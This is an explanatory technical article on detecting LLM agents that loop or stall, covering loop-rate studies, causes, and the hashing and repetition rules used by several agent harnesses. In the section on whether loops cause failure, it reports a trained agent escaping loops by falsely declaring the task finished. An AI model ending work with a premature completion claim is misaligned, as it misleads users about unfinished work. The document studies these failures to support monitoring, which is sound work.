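# Detecting stalled LLM agents from repeated responses, and handing them to a person

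## What a stalled agent is, and why agents repeat themselves

Stall detection is the part of an AI agent's software that identifies when the agent is still running but no longer making progress. An agent here means a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, sometimes for hundreds of rounds with nobody watching. Such agents write code, search the web and operate other programs. Besides doing something wrong, they can fail by issuing the same command or announcing the same plan repeatedly until the budget runs out.

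Software can detect a stall by comparing each response with earlier ones. It may compare fingerprints, which are short values that a hash function computes from the responses, with identical responses always giving identical values. Or it may make a semantic comparison, which checks whether two responses say or do the same thing in different words. The software can then send a recovery prompt, a message meant to get the agent to act differently. If the agent still stalls, the software can escalate by pausing the run and passing the decision to a person. These steps can be harmful if the alarm is false, meaning that the agent was making progress.

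### The agent loop

A language model on its own only turns text into text. The program around it, called the harness, sends the requests, runs the tools, keeps the record and decides whether the run continues.

A step begins when the harness sends the model a request containing the task, a list of available tools and the record of the run so far. The model returns a response, which may be text, a tool call or both. A tool call names a tool and supplies its arguments, for instance a shell command. The harness runs the tool and adds the result, called the observation, to the record. It then sends the next request, which is longer than the last by one response and one observation. The model retains nothing between requests, so it can take its earlier actions into account only if the request includes them.

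Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a function that reads dates. The agent runs the function's test, which fails with an error about the date format. In its next response, the agent says it will correct the format and run the test again, but it runs the test without editing any file. The same error comes back, and the agent responds with the same plan and the same test call. The result cannot change because the project has not changed, and by step 30 the record contains about twenty copies of the same exchange.

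### Crashes, stalls and long runs

A stall is harder to deal with than a crash. When the harness loses its connection to the model, or a tool fails in a way the code does not handle, the run ends and leaves an error in the log. The coding agent with the date function logs no such error, because every request gets a reply and every test run completes normally, even when the test fails. A monitor that checks only whether the process is alive would therefore treat this run as healthy.

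It has nevertheless stalled, meaning that it is using steps without bringing the task nearer to completion. Not every stall involves repetition. For example, an agent can open many irrelevant files in a code base without opening the same one twice. Comparing responses can find only loops, which are stalls that leave exact or approximate repetition in the record.

It is harder to tell a stall from a long run that is still making progress. An agent that converts forty source files to a new library may need eighty steps, half of which may be the same test command, run after each edit. An agent waiting for a build server may check the job's status every minute until the job ends. The calls in this kind of productive repetition can look exactly like the calls in a loop.

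Most harnesses rely on a cap on steps or spending. Agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses, include one. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists LangChain's maximum number of iterations, LangGraph's recursion limit and the OpenAI Agents SDK's maximum number of turns. A cap limits the loss, and running an agent without one would be reckless, but it measures only consumption. If the coding agent stalls at step 10 under a cap of 100, the developer pays for ninety useless steps. The run then ends with the same limit-reached notice that an agent one edit short of success would produce. Lowering the cap to 30 saves money on the stalled run but also stops the eighty-step conversion before it finishes.

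An agent that reaches its token limit may have stopped making useful progress long before. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, reports how government testers ran two open-source models, labelled E and F, on security puzzles where the agent must find a hidden string. Each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. On Cybench, the harder of two puzzle collections, Model E reached that limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. When the testers doubled the limit to 5 million tokens, the success rate barely changed. Both models had reached the point of diminishing returns before one million tokens. Across the exercise's baseline runs, failed attempts averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28.

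### How often agents loop

Any figure for the frequency of loops depends on what counts as one. The most exact definition comes from researchers at Google and three universities. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, write aₜ for the tool call at step t and oₜ for its observation. They pass the call through a canonicalisation κ, which rewrites it in a standard form so that differences of format do not count (here, differences of whitespace and of the order of arguments). Each step then has a signature:

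xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

Step t is a looping action if xₜ = xᵢ for some earlier step i, with the two observations byte-for-byte identical. A run loops if it contains at least one looping action, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop.

Under this definition, a repeated call is a looping action only if it returns the same observation. If the coding agent edits the date function, reruns the test and gets a different error, that call is a repeat but not a looping action. One looping action is enough to mark a whole run as looping. In one run that Chen and colleagues print, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid, with one tool that finds the next unvisited server and another that marks a server as visited. It called the search tool three times from the same cell and got the same coordinates each time, because it had not yet marked the server it had found. It marked the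 server later in the run, so it had looped without stalling for good. A loop rate therefore doesn't estimate how many runs stall permanently.

Chen and colleagues measured loop rates mainly on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into tasks an agent must solve through many small tool calls. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, looped in 29.0% of runs when every request carried the full history and in 57.3% when the harness compressed it. Harnesses commonly compress the history because a model can read only so much text at once. In this study, once the history exceeded 4,096 tokens, the harness kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and replaced everything in between with a summary written by the same model. Lowering the threshold to 2,048 tokens raised the loop rate to 64.7%. The relative increase was larger when measured per action, with exact repeats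 rising from 6.6% of all actions with the full history to 24.8% with summaries.

Other models mostly follow the same pattern, at different levels.

| Model | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, summarised history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5% | 65.5% |
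| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 61.9% |

The Gemini rows cover only the tasks long enough to trigger compression, and longer runs loop more often anyway. Over all 300 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 21.3% of runs without compression and 34.3% with it. The researchers also had to set Gemini's threshold at 1,400 tokens for compression to occur in such short tasks. Nobody would compress that early in a product, so the results are better evidence that compression increases looping than of how much it does so in daily use. Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, since it looped just as much with its full history available.

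The joint testing exercise instead counted attempts in which the agent called the same tool with exactly the same arguments in three or more consecutive turns. Model F did so in 12.4% of its attempts and Model E in 28.9%. In one recorded example, an agent typed the navigation command "HEAD NORTH" into a terminal session three times in a row. This rule is stricter than the DeLoop definition in that it excludes single repeats and repeats with other calls in between, but looser in that it ignores the observation, so an agent that polls a build server three times in a row would count. The two sets of percentages are therefore not directly comparable, though both show that repetition is not rare. It was also known before this year. Chen and colleagues cite AgentBench, a benchmark published in 2024, where agents that overran their task limit did so mainly because they repeated earlier content.

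### Whether loops cause failure

Runs with a loop fail more often. In the summarised setting, Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its looping runs and 68% of its loop-free runs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. Chen and colleagues found that looping runs failed more often in all six models they compared, with average failure rates of 59.5% for looping runs and 33.4% for loop-free runs. Looping runs are also longer. Qwen3-8B's looping runs contained 6.5 looping actions on average and executed 10.5 more actions than its loop-free runs.

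A hard task can cause both loops and failure, so the figures do not show that loops make runs fail. When the joint exercise's testers had a language model scan transcripts from the easier puzzle collection, it flagged repetitive actions much more often on puzzles the agents usually failed than on puzzles they usually solved. An agent that has no idea how to proceed will repeat itself, but it would fail even without the repetition.

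Run length also makes the comparison harder to interpret. A run counts as looping if it contains even one repeat, so each additional step is another chance to be counted, and runs that are going badly tend to be long. With the full history, 2.3% of Qwen3-8B's actions in the first five steps were repeats, compared with 13.9% in steps 15 to 19 among runs that got that far.

A better test is to remove the loops and see whether success improves. Chen and colleagues did this by training the models to prefer a later, non-repeating action to the repeated one. For Qwen3-8B, the loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1%. If loops accounted for the whole 17-point gap in failure, that drop should have raised success by roughly 9 points, but success rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. For Qwen3-14B, the expected gain by the same calculation was about 7 points, and success rose by 7.2 points, from 45.1% to 52.3%.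 Success rose by 7.1 points for Qwen3-32B.

So the smallest model's loops look like a symptom of failure, while the larger models' loops may have kept them from completing tasks they could otherwise solve. This is uncertain because the training changed more than the repetition. Qwen3-8B's runs shrank from 15 steps to fewer than 5. When the researchers put the trained model back at points where a loop had occurred, it declared the task finished 24.0% of the time, against 3.6% before training. If an agent escapes a loop by submitting a wrong answer early, it saves money but still fails the task.

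A loop is a good sign that a run is in trouble. Stopping the run saves the cost of the remaining steps, but the agent may still be unable to complete the task.

### Lost records and ignored records

A capable model can call the same test twenty times partly because of what is missing from the request sent to it. If the record of an earlier call has dropped out, nothing in the request shows that the call has already happened, so the original reason for making it still appears to apply.

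Chen and colleagues tested whether omitting the record of a tool call makes a model repeat it. They took 300 histories from 253 CodeGym tasks, each cut off just before Qwen3-8B was due to choose its next action, and made two versions of each. One kept the latest completed tool call and its observation, and the other left them out. They then sampled the next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Because the two versions differ only in that record, this is evidence that its absence causes at least the immediate repeat.

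The wording of the record hardly matters. In a companion test at 150 points where the agent had looped, the repeat rate was 15.3% with the original exchange in the request and 17.6% with a one-line statement of the call and its result instead. Deleting the record raised the rate to 43.3%. Yet listing past calls in a summary did not solve the problem, even though these results suggest it should. Chen and colleagues tried summaries with a trace of every executed call, and others with a ledger of actions already tried. Loop rates were between 52.0% and 62.7%, no real improvement on the ordinary summary's 57.3%, and the ledger had the highest rate.

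Models also repeat calls that are still in their context. In 25.2% of the compressed runs, Qwen3-8B repeated a call that appeared verbatim in its current request. In another 32.1%, a summary had replaced every call it repeated. The first figure is close to the 29.0% for the same model with its full history, which suggests that the model tends to repeat calls even when they remain in its context, and that compression causes additional loops.

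The model seems more likely to repeat an action when more history separates it from that action. Right after an action had run, the model repeated it in only 4.9% of samples. At the later points where it had looped, the rate was 16.5%, although the action was still in the record. The coding agent's failed test is always the most recent thing in its record, so on these numbers an immediate repeat should be rare. But even a low rate per step can produce repeats over a long run, and none of these probes measured what happens once a record already contains five or ten copies of the same exchange.

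The fault can also lie outside the model. In the joint exercise, some puzzles required a file from the internet that the test machine could not reach, and one puzzle's instructions gave the wrong name for a file. An agent in that position may have no good next action, and retrying the download is reasonable. But these faults do not explain why Model E repeated itself more than Model F, because a keyword search found signs of them in only 13% of Model E's failed attempts, compared with 40% of Model F's.

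### A narrowing choice of actions

Another line of explanation looks at the model's probabilities. A language model does not produce an action outright. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the harness's settings determine how a token gets picked. Entropy measures how spread out such probabilities are:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. If the coding agent gives equal probability to four actions, the entropy is 2 bits. If it gives 97% to rerunning the test and 1% to each of the other three, the entropy is about 0.24 bits, and rerunning the test is very nearly all it will ever do.

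In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues hypothesize that loops grow out of a gradual collapse of this kind. They studied agents that work through a command line and computed the entropy of each action from the probabilities of its tokens. According to them, the entropy drifts away from that of normal runs tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition starts. They compare the most recent stretch of a run with a baseline from runs that did not loop, using the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether the values in one sample tend to be higher than those in another. The resulting score could warn of a loop before any response repeats.

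An early warning would be useful, because a harness can count four identical test runs only after they have happened. But low entropy may precede a loop without causing it. Low entropy is also expected when a model has correctly worked out the next command, so a threshold that catches an approaching loop may also flag an agent that is working well. The method also needs token probabilities, which a harness cannot compute if it receives only finished text from a provider.

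If the collapse caused the loops, restoring variety should stop them. Duan and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities, in response to the state of the run. The loop rate fell from 26.7% to 22.9% for the model Klear-8B-SFT and from 13.7% to 8.2% for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. Summarising the history helped slightly less, lowering the rates to 24.5% and 9.6%. Most of the loops remained under either method. These reductions are also hard to reconcile with the DeLoop measurements, where summaries raised the loop rate and a fixed temperature of 0.7 raised it again, from 57.3% to 63.3%.

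The two studies may not contradict each other. Duan and colleagues used summarising to clear away a record that had gone bad, whereas the DeLoop experiments used it as routine compression, which also discards good records. A temperature that adapts to the run also differs from one that stays high throughout. More varied output does not necessarily mean more progress, however. In the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues found that raising Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 increased the number of distinct tool messages by about 142%, while its average score fell by about 39%. The entropy account is best treated as a promising description of how loops begin in some models, because its causal claim is still unsettled.

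### Loops in the program around the model

The repetition described so far comes from the model's choices, which the harness carries out. The harness can also cause repetition itself, when it contains a loop with no exit that the developer controls. Hou and colleagues call this an infinite agentic loop, a path through the program that keeps triggering model calls, tool calls or further agents with no effective limit.

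A planning routine in a project named LiteRAG shows how easily an agent can get stuck repeating itself. The code asks the model for a plan and tries to parse the reply. If parsing fails, it discards the error and asks again. If a later check rejects the plan, it resets the success flag and asks again. There is no limit on attempts, time or tokens, so a model that keeps returning malformed plans will keep receiving the same request. A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar loop. When the model returns an empty answer, the code adds a recovery prompt telling it to respond with real output and tries again, also without limit, so the request grows with each attempt.

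Hou and colleagues built a tool, IAL-Scan, that searches source code for such paths without running it. An ordinary search for endless loops would miss many of them, because a developer using a framework can declare that the model's output goes to a tool and the tool's output goes back to the model without writing a loop in the code. IAL-Scan therefore translates each project into a common description of its model calls, tool calls, stored state, limits and exits, using built-in knowledge of eight frameworks' conventions. From this description it builds a graph of which operations can lead to which others. It then searches for groups of operations in which each can reach all the others, since any such group can repeat.

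Most loops in agent programs are harmless, so a loop is suspect only if no limit covers its whole path. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit. A ten-turn limit on an inner agent is also not enough if an outer routine can restart that agent forever. A language model then reviews the suspect loops and can discard some but cannot add any.

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public repositories of agent software written in Python. The code analysis produced 340 candidates, the language model's review reduced them to 74, and two of the researchers read those by hand. They confirmed 68, in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The six false reports were all loops that had a limit somewhere the tool did not recognise. Retries without a limit were the most common pattern, with 17 cases, followed by tool calling that ends only when the model stops calling tools (16)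 and conversations between several agents with no cap on turns (14).

The tool's precision is easier to measure than the number of such paths it misses, which is unknown. Hou and colleagues checked 239 places that only their two comparison methods had flagged and found seven genuine cases, but that check could not find paths that all three methods missed. The language model's review is also unstable, since 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases survived it in repeated runs over the same candidates. A case was "confirmed" if a reader of the code agreed that no firm limit covers the path, which did not require seeing the program fail to stop. The 47 projects, well under 1% of those examined, therefore do not measure how often deployed agents get stuck.

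IAL-Scan would also find nothing wrong with the coding agent and its date function. The agent's harness caps the whole path at 100 steps, so the program is sound by this standard. Hou and colleagues expressly exclude failures to make progress that the code alone does not reveal. The ninety wasted steps appear only in the record of the run, where the same call and the same error repeat until the limit.

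## Exact comparison: hashing responses, tool calls and results

When the coding agent runs the same failing test twenty times, a program can find the identical entries in the agent's record without interpreting their content. Many harnesses compare hashes of the entries instead of the full text, because one observation may run to thousands of lines.

### What a hash function does

A hash function turns an input of any length into a value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, returns 256 bits whether the input is a two-word command or a megabyte of test output. If one character of the input changes, the new value has no visible relation to the old one.

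Identical inputs always have the same fingerprint, so different fingerprints prove that the inputs differ. If the fingerprints match, the inputs are almost certainly identical. Fingerprints can't be used to measure how similar two inputs are, because adding one space to a command changes its fingerprint as thoroughly as replacing it with an unrelated command.

The small remaining doubt comes from collisions. There are more possible inputs than values, so some different inputs must share a value. If a harness stores n fingerprints of b bits each, the chance that any two different inputs among them collide is about

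n² / 2^(b+1)

The detector *doom loop*, published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, keeps only 48 bits of each MD5 hash. Cryptographers no longer trust MD5 because an attacker can construct collisions, but only accidental collisions matter here. By the formula, the chance of one among 30 such fingerprints is below two in a trillion.

Hashing takes almost no time compared with the model request that every step needs anyway. According to the documentation of Microloop, a small loop detector, one check takes 460 nanoseconds, while asking a language model whether the agent is looping takes 1.5 seconds. These figures come from the product's own benchmark, but they differ by a factor of about three million, so even a large error would leave hashing far faster. Hashing also needs little storage, since a thousand SHA-256 fingerprints take up 32 kilobytes.

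### The algorithm on the coding agent

A basic detector needs two settings, the number of recent fingerprints it keeps (W) and the number of those that must be equal to raise an alarm (k).

```
window = empty list

after each step:
    s = canonicalise(tool call, observation)
    h = hash(s)
    append h to window
    if window holds more than W entries, drop the oldest
    if h occurs at least k times in window, raise an alarm
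```

Suppose that the coding agent stalls at step 10 and that the test prints exactly the same error each time. With W = 10 and k = 4, the last few steps look like this:

| Step | Action and result | Fingerprint | Copies in window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Opens the file with the date function | h1 | 1 |
| 9 | Searches for code that calls the function | h2 | 1 |
| 10 | Runs the test, gets the date-format error | h3 | 1 |
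| 11 | Runs the test, gets the same error | h3 | 2 |
| 12 | Runs the test, gets the same error | h3 | 3 |
| 13 | Runs the test, gets the same error | h3 | 4 (alarm) |

If the harness stops the run at step 13 instead of at the 100-step cap, it saves 87 steps. If the agent had edited the function at step 11 and then received a different error, the new call and error would have produced h4 and h5, and the count for h3 would have stayed at 1.

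A lower k raises the alarm sooner but also flags agents that would have recovered. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the agent that counted server clusters recovered after its third identical search, so k = 3 would have interrupted it. Their definition of a looping action is equivalent to k = 2 with an unlimited window. A harness can apply it by storing all the run's fingerprints in a set and checking whether each new one is already there, which takes a single lookup however long the run is. This is useful for counting repeats in research, but as an alarm it would go off in more than a quarter of Qwen3-8B's runs, even with the full history.

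### What goes into the fingerprint

The pseudocode hashes the tool call together with its observation. Other detectors include more or less in the hash, and this choice determines which loops they can find.

Hashing the text of the response catches an agent that announces the same plan over and over without calling a tool. It misses the repetition if the agent changes "I will fix the date format" to "Let me correct the date format", which methods that compare meaning are meant to handle. Hashing the text alone can also produce false matches. For example, an agent converting forty files may write "Now the next file" before each edit, even though the edits are different.

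A fingerprint of the tool name and arguments leaves out such remarks. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that uses one. Its developers had seen agents repeatedly try to read a file that did not exist. Limits on iterations and consecutive reads triggered too late, and on any repeated type of tool, whereas fingerprints of the exact call caught the loop within three repetitions. The harness can compute the fingerprint and intervene before it runs the repeated call.

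However, a detector that hashes only calls cannot distinguish the test runs of the agent with forty files from the coding agent's useless ones. It also misses an agent that pages aimlessly through a long log, because each request has a new starting position. In the harness from *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a read at a new position ends a sequence of repeats. That is correct if the agent needs the rest of the file, but the rule would also end the sequence if the file were irrelevant.

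Including the result in the hash separates many of these cases. One version of *doom loop* hashes only the tool name and arguments. Another, apparently later, version also hashes the result, so that checking a job whose status keeps changing does not count as a loop. But the harness has to run the call before it can compute this fingerprint, and the result may contain details that change without any progress, such as the time a test took.

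The harness can check the state of the environment when the observation is misleading. For the coding agent, it could hash the test command together with the contents of the project's source files. Those files stay the same between test runs, so the fingerprints match even if the test prints a new duration each time. Any edit to those files would change the fingerprint, even if the edit was useless. The method would also miss the loop if each test run wrote a new log into one of the hashed folders.

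When an agent works on a graphical screen, the harness can hash what the screen shows. zeptoclaw, an agent library written in Rust, hashes the elements on the screen and raises an alert at the third consecutive observation without a change. *AutoControl's Stuck-Loop Guard (Agent Loop Progress Detection)* treats an unchanging screenshot as a sign of a stall, and separately checks for repeated and alternating actions. Checking for an unchanged screen catches clicks that have no effect, even if the agent tries a different button each time. If the hash covers every pixel, though, a clock in the corner can hide the stall. A long download can also cause a false alarm by leaving the screen unchanged while the task advances.

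### Repetition within one response

All these fingerprints require a completed response. But a model can also repeat a phrase within a single response until it reaches its output limit. The harness would then record only one step, with nothing earlier to compare it to.

Models usually send text to the harness as they produce it, so the harness can check for repetition before the response ends. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, hashes short chunks of the text. According to comments in its code (Google, 2025), a fixed-length window slides along the text, and the program records where each chunk has appeared before. It raises an alarm when one chunk has appeared a set number of times, an average of no more than five chunk lengths apart. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents as released in July 2026, reports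 that this number is ten.

Suppose the chunk length is 20 characters and a model keeps repeating a 60-character sentence. A chunk from the middle of the sentence recurs every 60 characters, well within the limit of 100. The tenth copy of the chunk ends 560 characters after the first began, so the harness can cut the response off at about the tenth repetition. Sliding the chunk along the text matters because separate blocks could split the sentence at different points each time and give different hashes.

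The limit on distance prevents alarms about a phrase that recurs naturally in a long answer, such as a product name in every section. But with the same 20-character chunks, a model that repeats a 300-character paragraph never triggers the alarm, because every chunk recurs 300 characters later, beyond the limit. Code can also repeat harmlessly, so Gemini CLI turns the check off inside code blocks. As a result, a model that repeats the same line of code there isn't detected.

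Google's program also compares the text itself whenever two hashes match, so a hash collision can't cause a false match. OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection* describes a simpler text check, which is an optional feature in the development kit for OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. The check looks for a phrase that repeats at the end of a response and for a response identical to the previous one.

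### Streaks, windows and cycles

Once the harness has a fingerprint for each step, it needs a rule for counting repeats. The rule that takes the least computation counts a streak, meaning equal fingerprints in consecutive steps. The harness stores the last fingerprint and a counter. If the new fingerprint matches, it adds one to the counter, and otherwise it resets the counter to one. Each step takes only one comparison. The joint testing exercise counted repeated calls this way.

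A streak ends at the first different step. If the coding agent runs the test three times, lists the files in a folder and runs the test three more times, the streak never exceeds three. Counting matches within a window of the last W steps still detects the repetition, because six of the last seven steps share a fingerprint. The harness makes at most W comparisons per step, or one lookup if it keeps a running total for every fingerprint.

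Counting repeats within a window can cause false alarms when the fingerprint covers only the call. An agent that alternates between editing and testing will soon have three identical test calls among its last 20, even though it hasn't stalled. The Rust library koda-core used this rule in version 0.2.6, counting three equal fingerprints among 20 calls as a loop. By version 0.2.9, it required five equal fingerprints in a row. According to a comment in the newer code, the normal cycle of reading, editing and testing never triggers the rule, because each step uses a different call.

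For the same reason, the streak rule cannot find an agent that alternates between two useless actions. Suppose the coding agent opens the date file (h1), runs the test (h3), opens the same file again and runs the test again, with identical results each time. The sequence is h1, h3, h1, h3, and no two neighbours are equal. A cycle test compares each step with the one p steps earlier instead:

xₜ = xₜ₋ₚ

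With p = 1 this is the streak rule, and with p = 2 it finds the alternation. To require m complete rounds of a cycle, the harness keeps a counter for each p, increasing it when the equation holds and resetting it when it does not. Once the counter reaches (m − 1) × p, the last m × p steps consist of m identical rounds. For example, three rounds of the two-step cycle take six steps, and the equation holds for the last four. Testing every p from 1 to 5 takes five comparisons per step.

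*Doom loop* tests for cycles of two to five calls and raises an alarm after two rounds. Two rounds would be too few if it compared only calls, but its fingerprints include the results, so an agent that edits and tests would have to make the same edit with the same outcome twice. Cycle tests still only detect calls that repeat in the same order. An agent that rereads the same three files in a different order each time can read them fifty times without triggering the alarm, whereas a window of recent calls would soon contain many copies of each read.

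OpenRouter's counting rule falls between a streak and a window. It keeps a separate streak for each tool. Calls to other tools do not interrupt that streak, but a change in the tool's inputs does. Alternating between opening the file and running the test would therefore lengthen both streaks. If the agent uses one tool to alternate between two files, however, the inputs change at every call and the streak never grows. The agent converting forty files would build up a streak on its test tool as long as it edits with a different tool, because OpenRouter compares inputs and not results. The rule sensibly counts identical parallel calls in one response as a single call, because the model has not yet seen any of their results.

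### The rules in OpenHands, Crush and Gemini CLI

OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, documents five patterns that its detector looks for in the events since the last message from the user:

- The same action produces the same observation at least four times.
- The same action results in an error at least three times.
- The agent sends at least three messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress.
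- Two pairs of action and observation alternate for at least six cycles.
- Errors about the size of the context window keep recurring.

The detector is on by default and can halt the run. It compares fields of the events directly, which gives the same result as comparing hashes of those fields. For an action, the fields are the tool's name, the action's content and the model's accompanying thought. Including the thought makes the comparison strict, so if the coding agent reruns the same test but explains itself in new words each time, its actions don't match.

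An older version of OpenHands' code gives more exact rules for some of the patterns. Its alternation check covers the last six pairs of action and observation, or three rounds of a two-step cycle, whereas the current documentation specifies six cycles. Three agent messages count as a monologue only if they are identical and no observation comes between them. The check for context errors requires at least ten notices that the harness has shortened the history. The lower threshold for errors applies only when the platform records an error event. A failing test does not qualify, because the command itself has run normally, so the coding agent gets a fourth attempt before the alarm.

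Crush, an open-source coding agent for the terminal, stops when more than five of its last ten steps have the same tool calls and results. To compare steps, the code in *loop_detection.go* computes one SHA-256 hash per step from the name, input and output of every tool call, with a zero byte after each part. Without these separators, the parts "ab" and "c" would give the same hash as "a" and "bc". huaiyuWangh contributed the check in a change titled *fix: detect and stop tool call infinite loops*, to stop agents that would otherwise run until they filled their context. A later copy of the file, from a fork of the project, keeps the same threshold and window size.

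The tests that huaiyuWangh added show that five equal steps among ten do not trigger the rule, and neither do five equal steps in a run of fewer than ten. An agent that strictly alternates between two actions never triggers it either, however long it continues, because each action accounts for exactly five of the last ten steps. The same limit keeps the rule from stopping an agent that edits forty files and gets "all tests passed" after each edit, since the identical test results also fill exactly half of the window. A step without tool calls takes up a place in the window but gets no fingerprint, so the rule cannot stop an agent that only writes text.

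Gemini CLI checks for repeated tool calls as well as repeated text. It stores the last call and counts how many times it repeats, and Barbaste and colleagues found that five identical calls in a row trigger the check. After thirty turns, the program also uses a language model to look for loops. *Google's Gemini CLI configuration* lists a setting that disables loop detection, which is "false" by default, so the checks run unless a user turns them off.

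*OpenClaw's Tool-loop detection* describes rules that allow far more repetitions. OpenClaw connects agents to messaging channels and other services. It keeps the last 30 tool calls and, when its detector is on, issues a warning at 10 repetitions and blocks the calls at 20 if their results are also identical. This detector is off by default, and the documentation recommends it mainly for smaller models. A narrower guard runs by default. After the harness compresses an overfull history, the guard checks the next three calls and aborts the run if all three have the same tool, arguments and result. Being strict at that point is sensible, given how much compression raised the loop rate in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

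If the coding agent repeats an identical step from step 10 onwards, these rules take effect at different points:

| Harness | What it compares | Rule | On by default | Takes effect at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Action and observation | 4 in a row | Yes | 13 |
| Gemini CLI | Tool call | 5 in a row | Yes | 14 |
| Crush | Tool calls and outputs | More than 5 in 10 steps | Yes | 15 |
| OpenClaw | Tool call, then also result | Warning at 10, block at 20 | No | 19 and 29 |

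The differences between the first three are small compared with a cap of 100 steps. What they compare matters more, because a detector that never matches two steps will not raise an alarm at any threshold. OpenHands, OpenClaw and OpenRouter document their rules but don't report how often those rules miss a loop or raise a false alarm, so the thresholds are best read as engineering judgements.

### Timestamps, formats and ignored fields

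Many test programs end their output with a line such as "1 failed in 0.42s", and the time can change with each run. If the fingerprint includes the observation, the coding agent's repeated steps then get the fingerprints h3, h4 and h5 instead of h3 three times. The count never rises above one, so the agent can repeat the test until it reaches the cap.

Tool arguments can also vary in form without changing in meaning. They usually arrive as JSON, a text format for named fields, where the order of the fields and the spacing between them don't matter. A model can send `{"path": "tests", "verbose": true}` in one step and `{"verbose":true,"path":"tests"}` in the next. The earlier version of *doom loop* hashed the raw text and so missed the repeat. The later version parses the arguments, sorts the fields by name and writes them out with uniform spacing before hashing. If the text is not valid JSON,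 it hashes the original. Crush hashes the raw input, so a change in field order makes two equivalent calls look different.

Sorting fields is safe because it removes only differences that cannot affect the call. Removing a duration requires a judgement about which parts of the data matter. OpenClaw makes one for shell commands, where it ignores the duration, the process number, the session identifier and the working directory when it checks whether results have changed. OpenHands ignores event identifiers and usage metrics. Such rules cover information that the harness attaches to a result. A time printed by the test program itself is part of the output text, and the harness has to find it there and replace it with a fixed word:

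"1 failed in 0.42s" → "1 failed in TIME"

Line numbers need similar treatment. Suppose the coding agent adds a comment above the faulty line before each test, so the error moves from line 41 to line 42 and then to line 43, but nothing else changes. Replacing the line number would make the observations equal again. Replacing every number would go too far, because "7 failed" and "2 failed" would also become equal, and the detector would treat an agent that had just fixed five tests as one that had made no progress.

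The right comparison differs from tool to tool, so OpenRouter lets developers define a key for each one. In its examples, two shell commands count as the same if the command and working directory match, even if their verbosity settings differ. Two searches count as the same if their text matches after the program removes surrounding spaces and ignores capitalization. If a model invents a new timestamp for every call, the developer can leave that field out of the key so that repeated calls still match. Ignoring capitalization would be a mistake for a tool that reads files, because "README" and "readme" are different files on many systems.

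Agents that operate a graphical screen need looser keys, because they rarely click on exactly the same pixel twice. *CANDID* (2026) describes a detector for such agents that checks each proposed action before it runs. To find cycles, the detector groups click positions within a set tolerance, keeps the full text of anything the agent types, and reduces other actions to their type. Clicks at (412, 300) and (414, 301) can then count as one action, though with a fixed grid, two equally close clicks could fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

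Recording only an action's type can make different steps look identical. A scroll recorded as "scroll", for example, loses its direction and distance. An agent reading a ten-page document might scroll down, click "Next", scroll down and click "Next" again. Its record would match that of an agent going back and forth on one page, so a cycle test could stop it halfway through the document.

The older OpenHands code has the same weakness in two places. For one type of file edit, it compares only the first three lines of the code that makes the edit. Three edits that differ only after those lines therefore count as the same action, and if each returns an error event, the detector reports a loop even if the errors differ. For shell commands, it treats two results as equal if the command and exit code (a number that usually indicates success or failure) match. Suppose an agent repeatedly runs a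 script that converts the next file in a queue, giving the same thought each time. The output names a different file on every run, but the command is unchanged and the exit code is always zero, so the detector would report a loop at the fourth successful conversion. The current OpenHands documentation describes comparing the observation's content, which distinguishes those four conversions. Under that rule, a test that prints its running time produces a new observation on every run.

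## Comparing meaning: word overlap, embeddings and model judges

Suppose the coding agent changes its wording every time. At step 10 it writes "I will rerun the test suite to confirm the failure" and runs `pytest tests`. At step 11 it writes "I will run the test suite again to confirm the failure" and runs `pytest -v tests`, which prints more detail about the same tests. At step 12 it names the test files one by one in the command. The project has not changed, so the agent learns nothing new from the second and third runs. But exact comparison finds no repeat, because the texts, commands and outputs differ.

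To catch this loop, the harness needs to compare what the responses mean. The method that takes the least compute is to count the words that two responses share. Another method takes more compute. It converts each response into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and compares the lists. The harness can also ask a second language model whether the responses mean the same thing.

### Word overlap

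Jaccard similarity is the usual measure of how many words two texts share. If A and B are the sets of distinct words in the two texts, it is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. Texts with no word in common score 0, and texts that use exactly the same words score 1.

Suppose a harness calls an agent's reasoning stagnant when the word overlap between two statements is at least 75%. The coding agent's first statement has nine distinct words and its second has ten. They share eight ("I", "will", "the", "test", "suite", "to", "confirm" and "failure"), while "rerun", "run" and "again" each appear in only one. The overlap is 8/11, or about 73%, so the harness misses the repeated plan.

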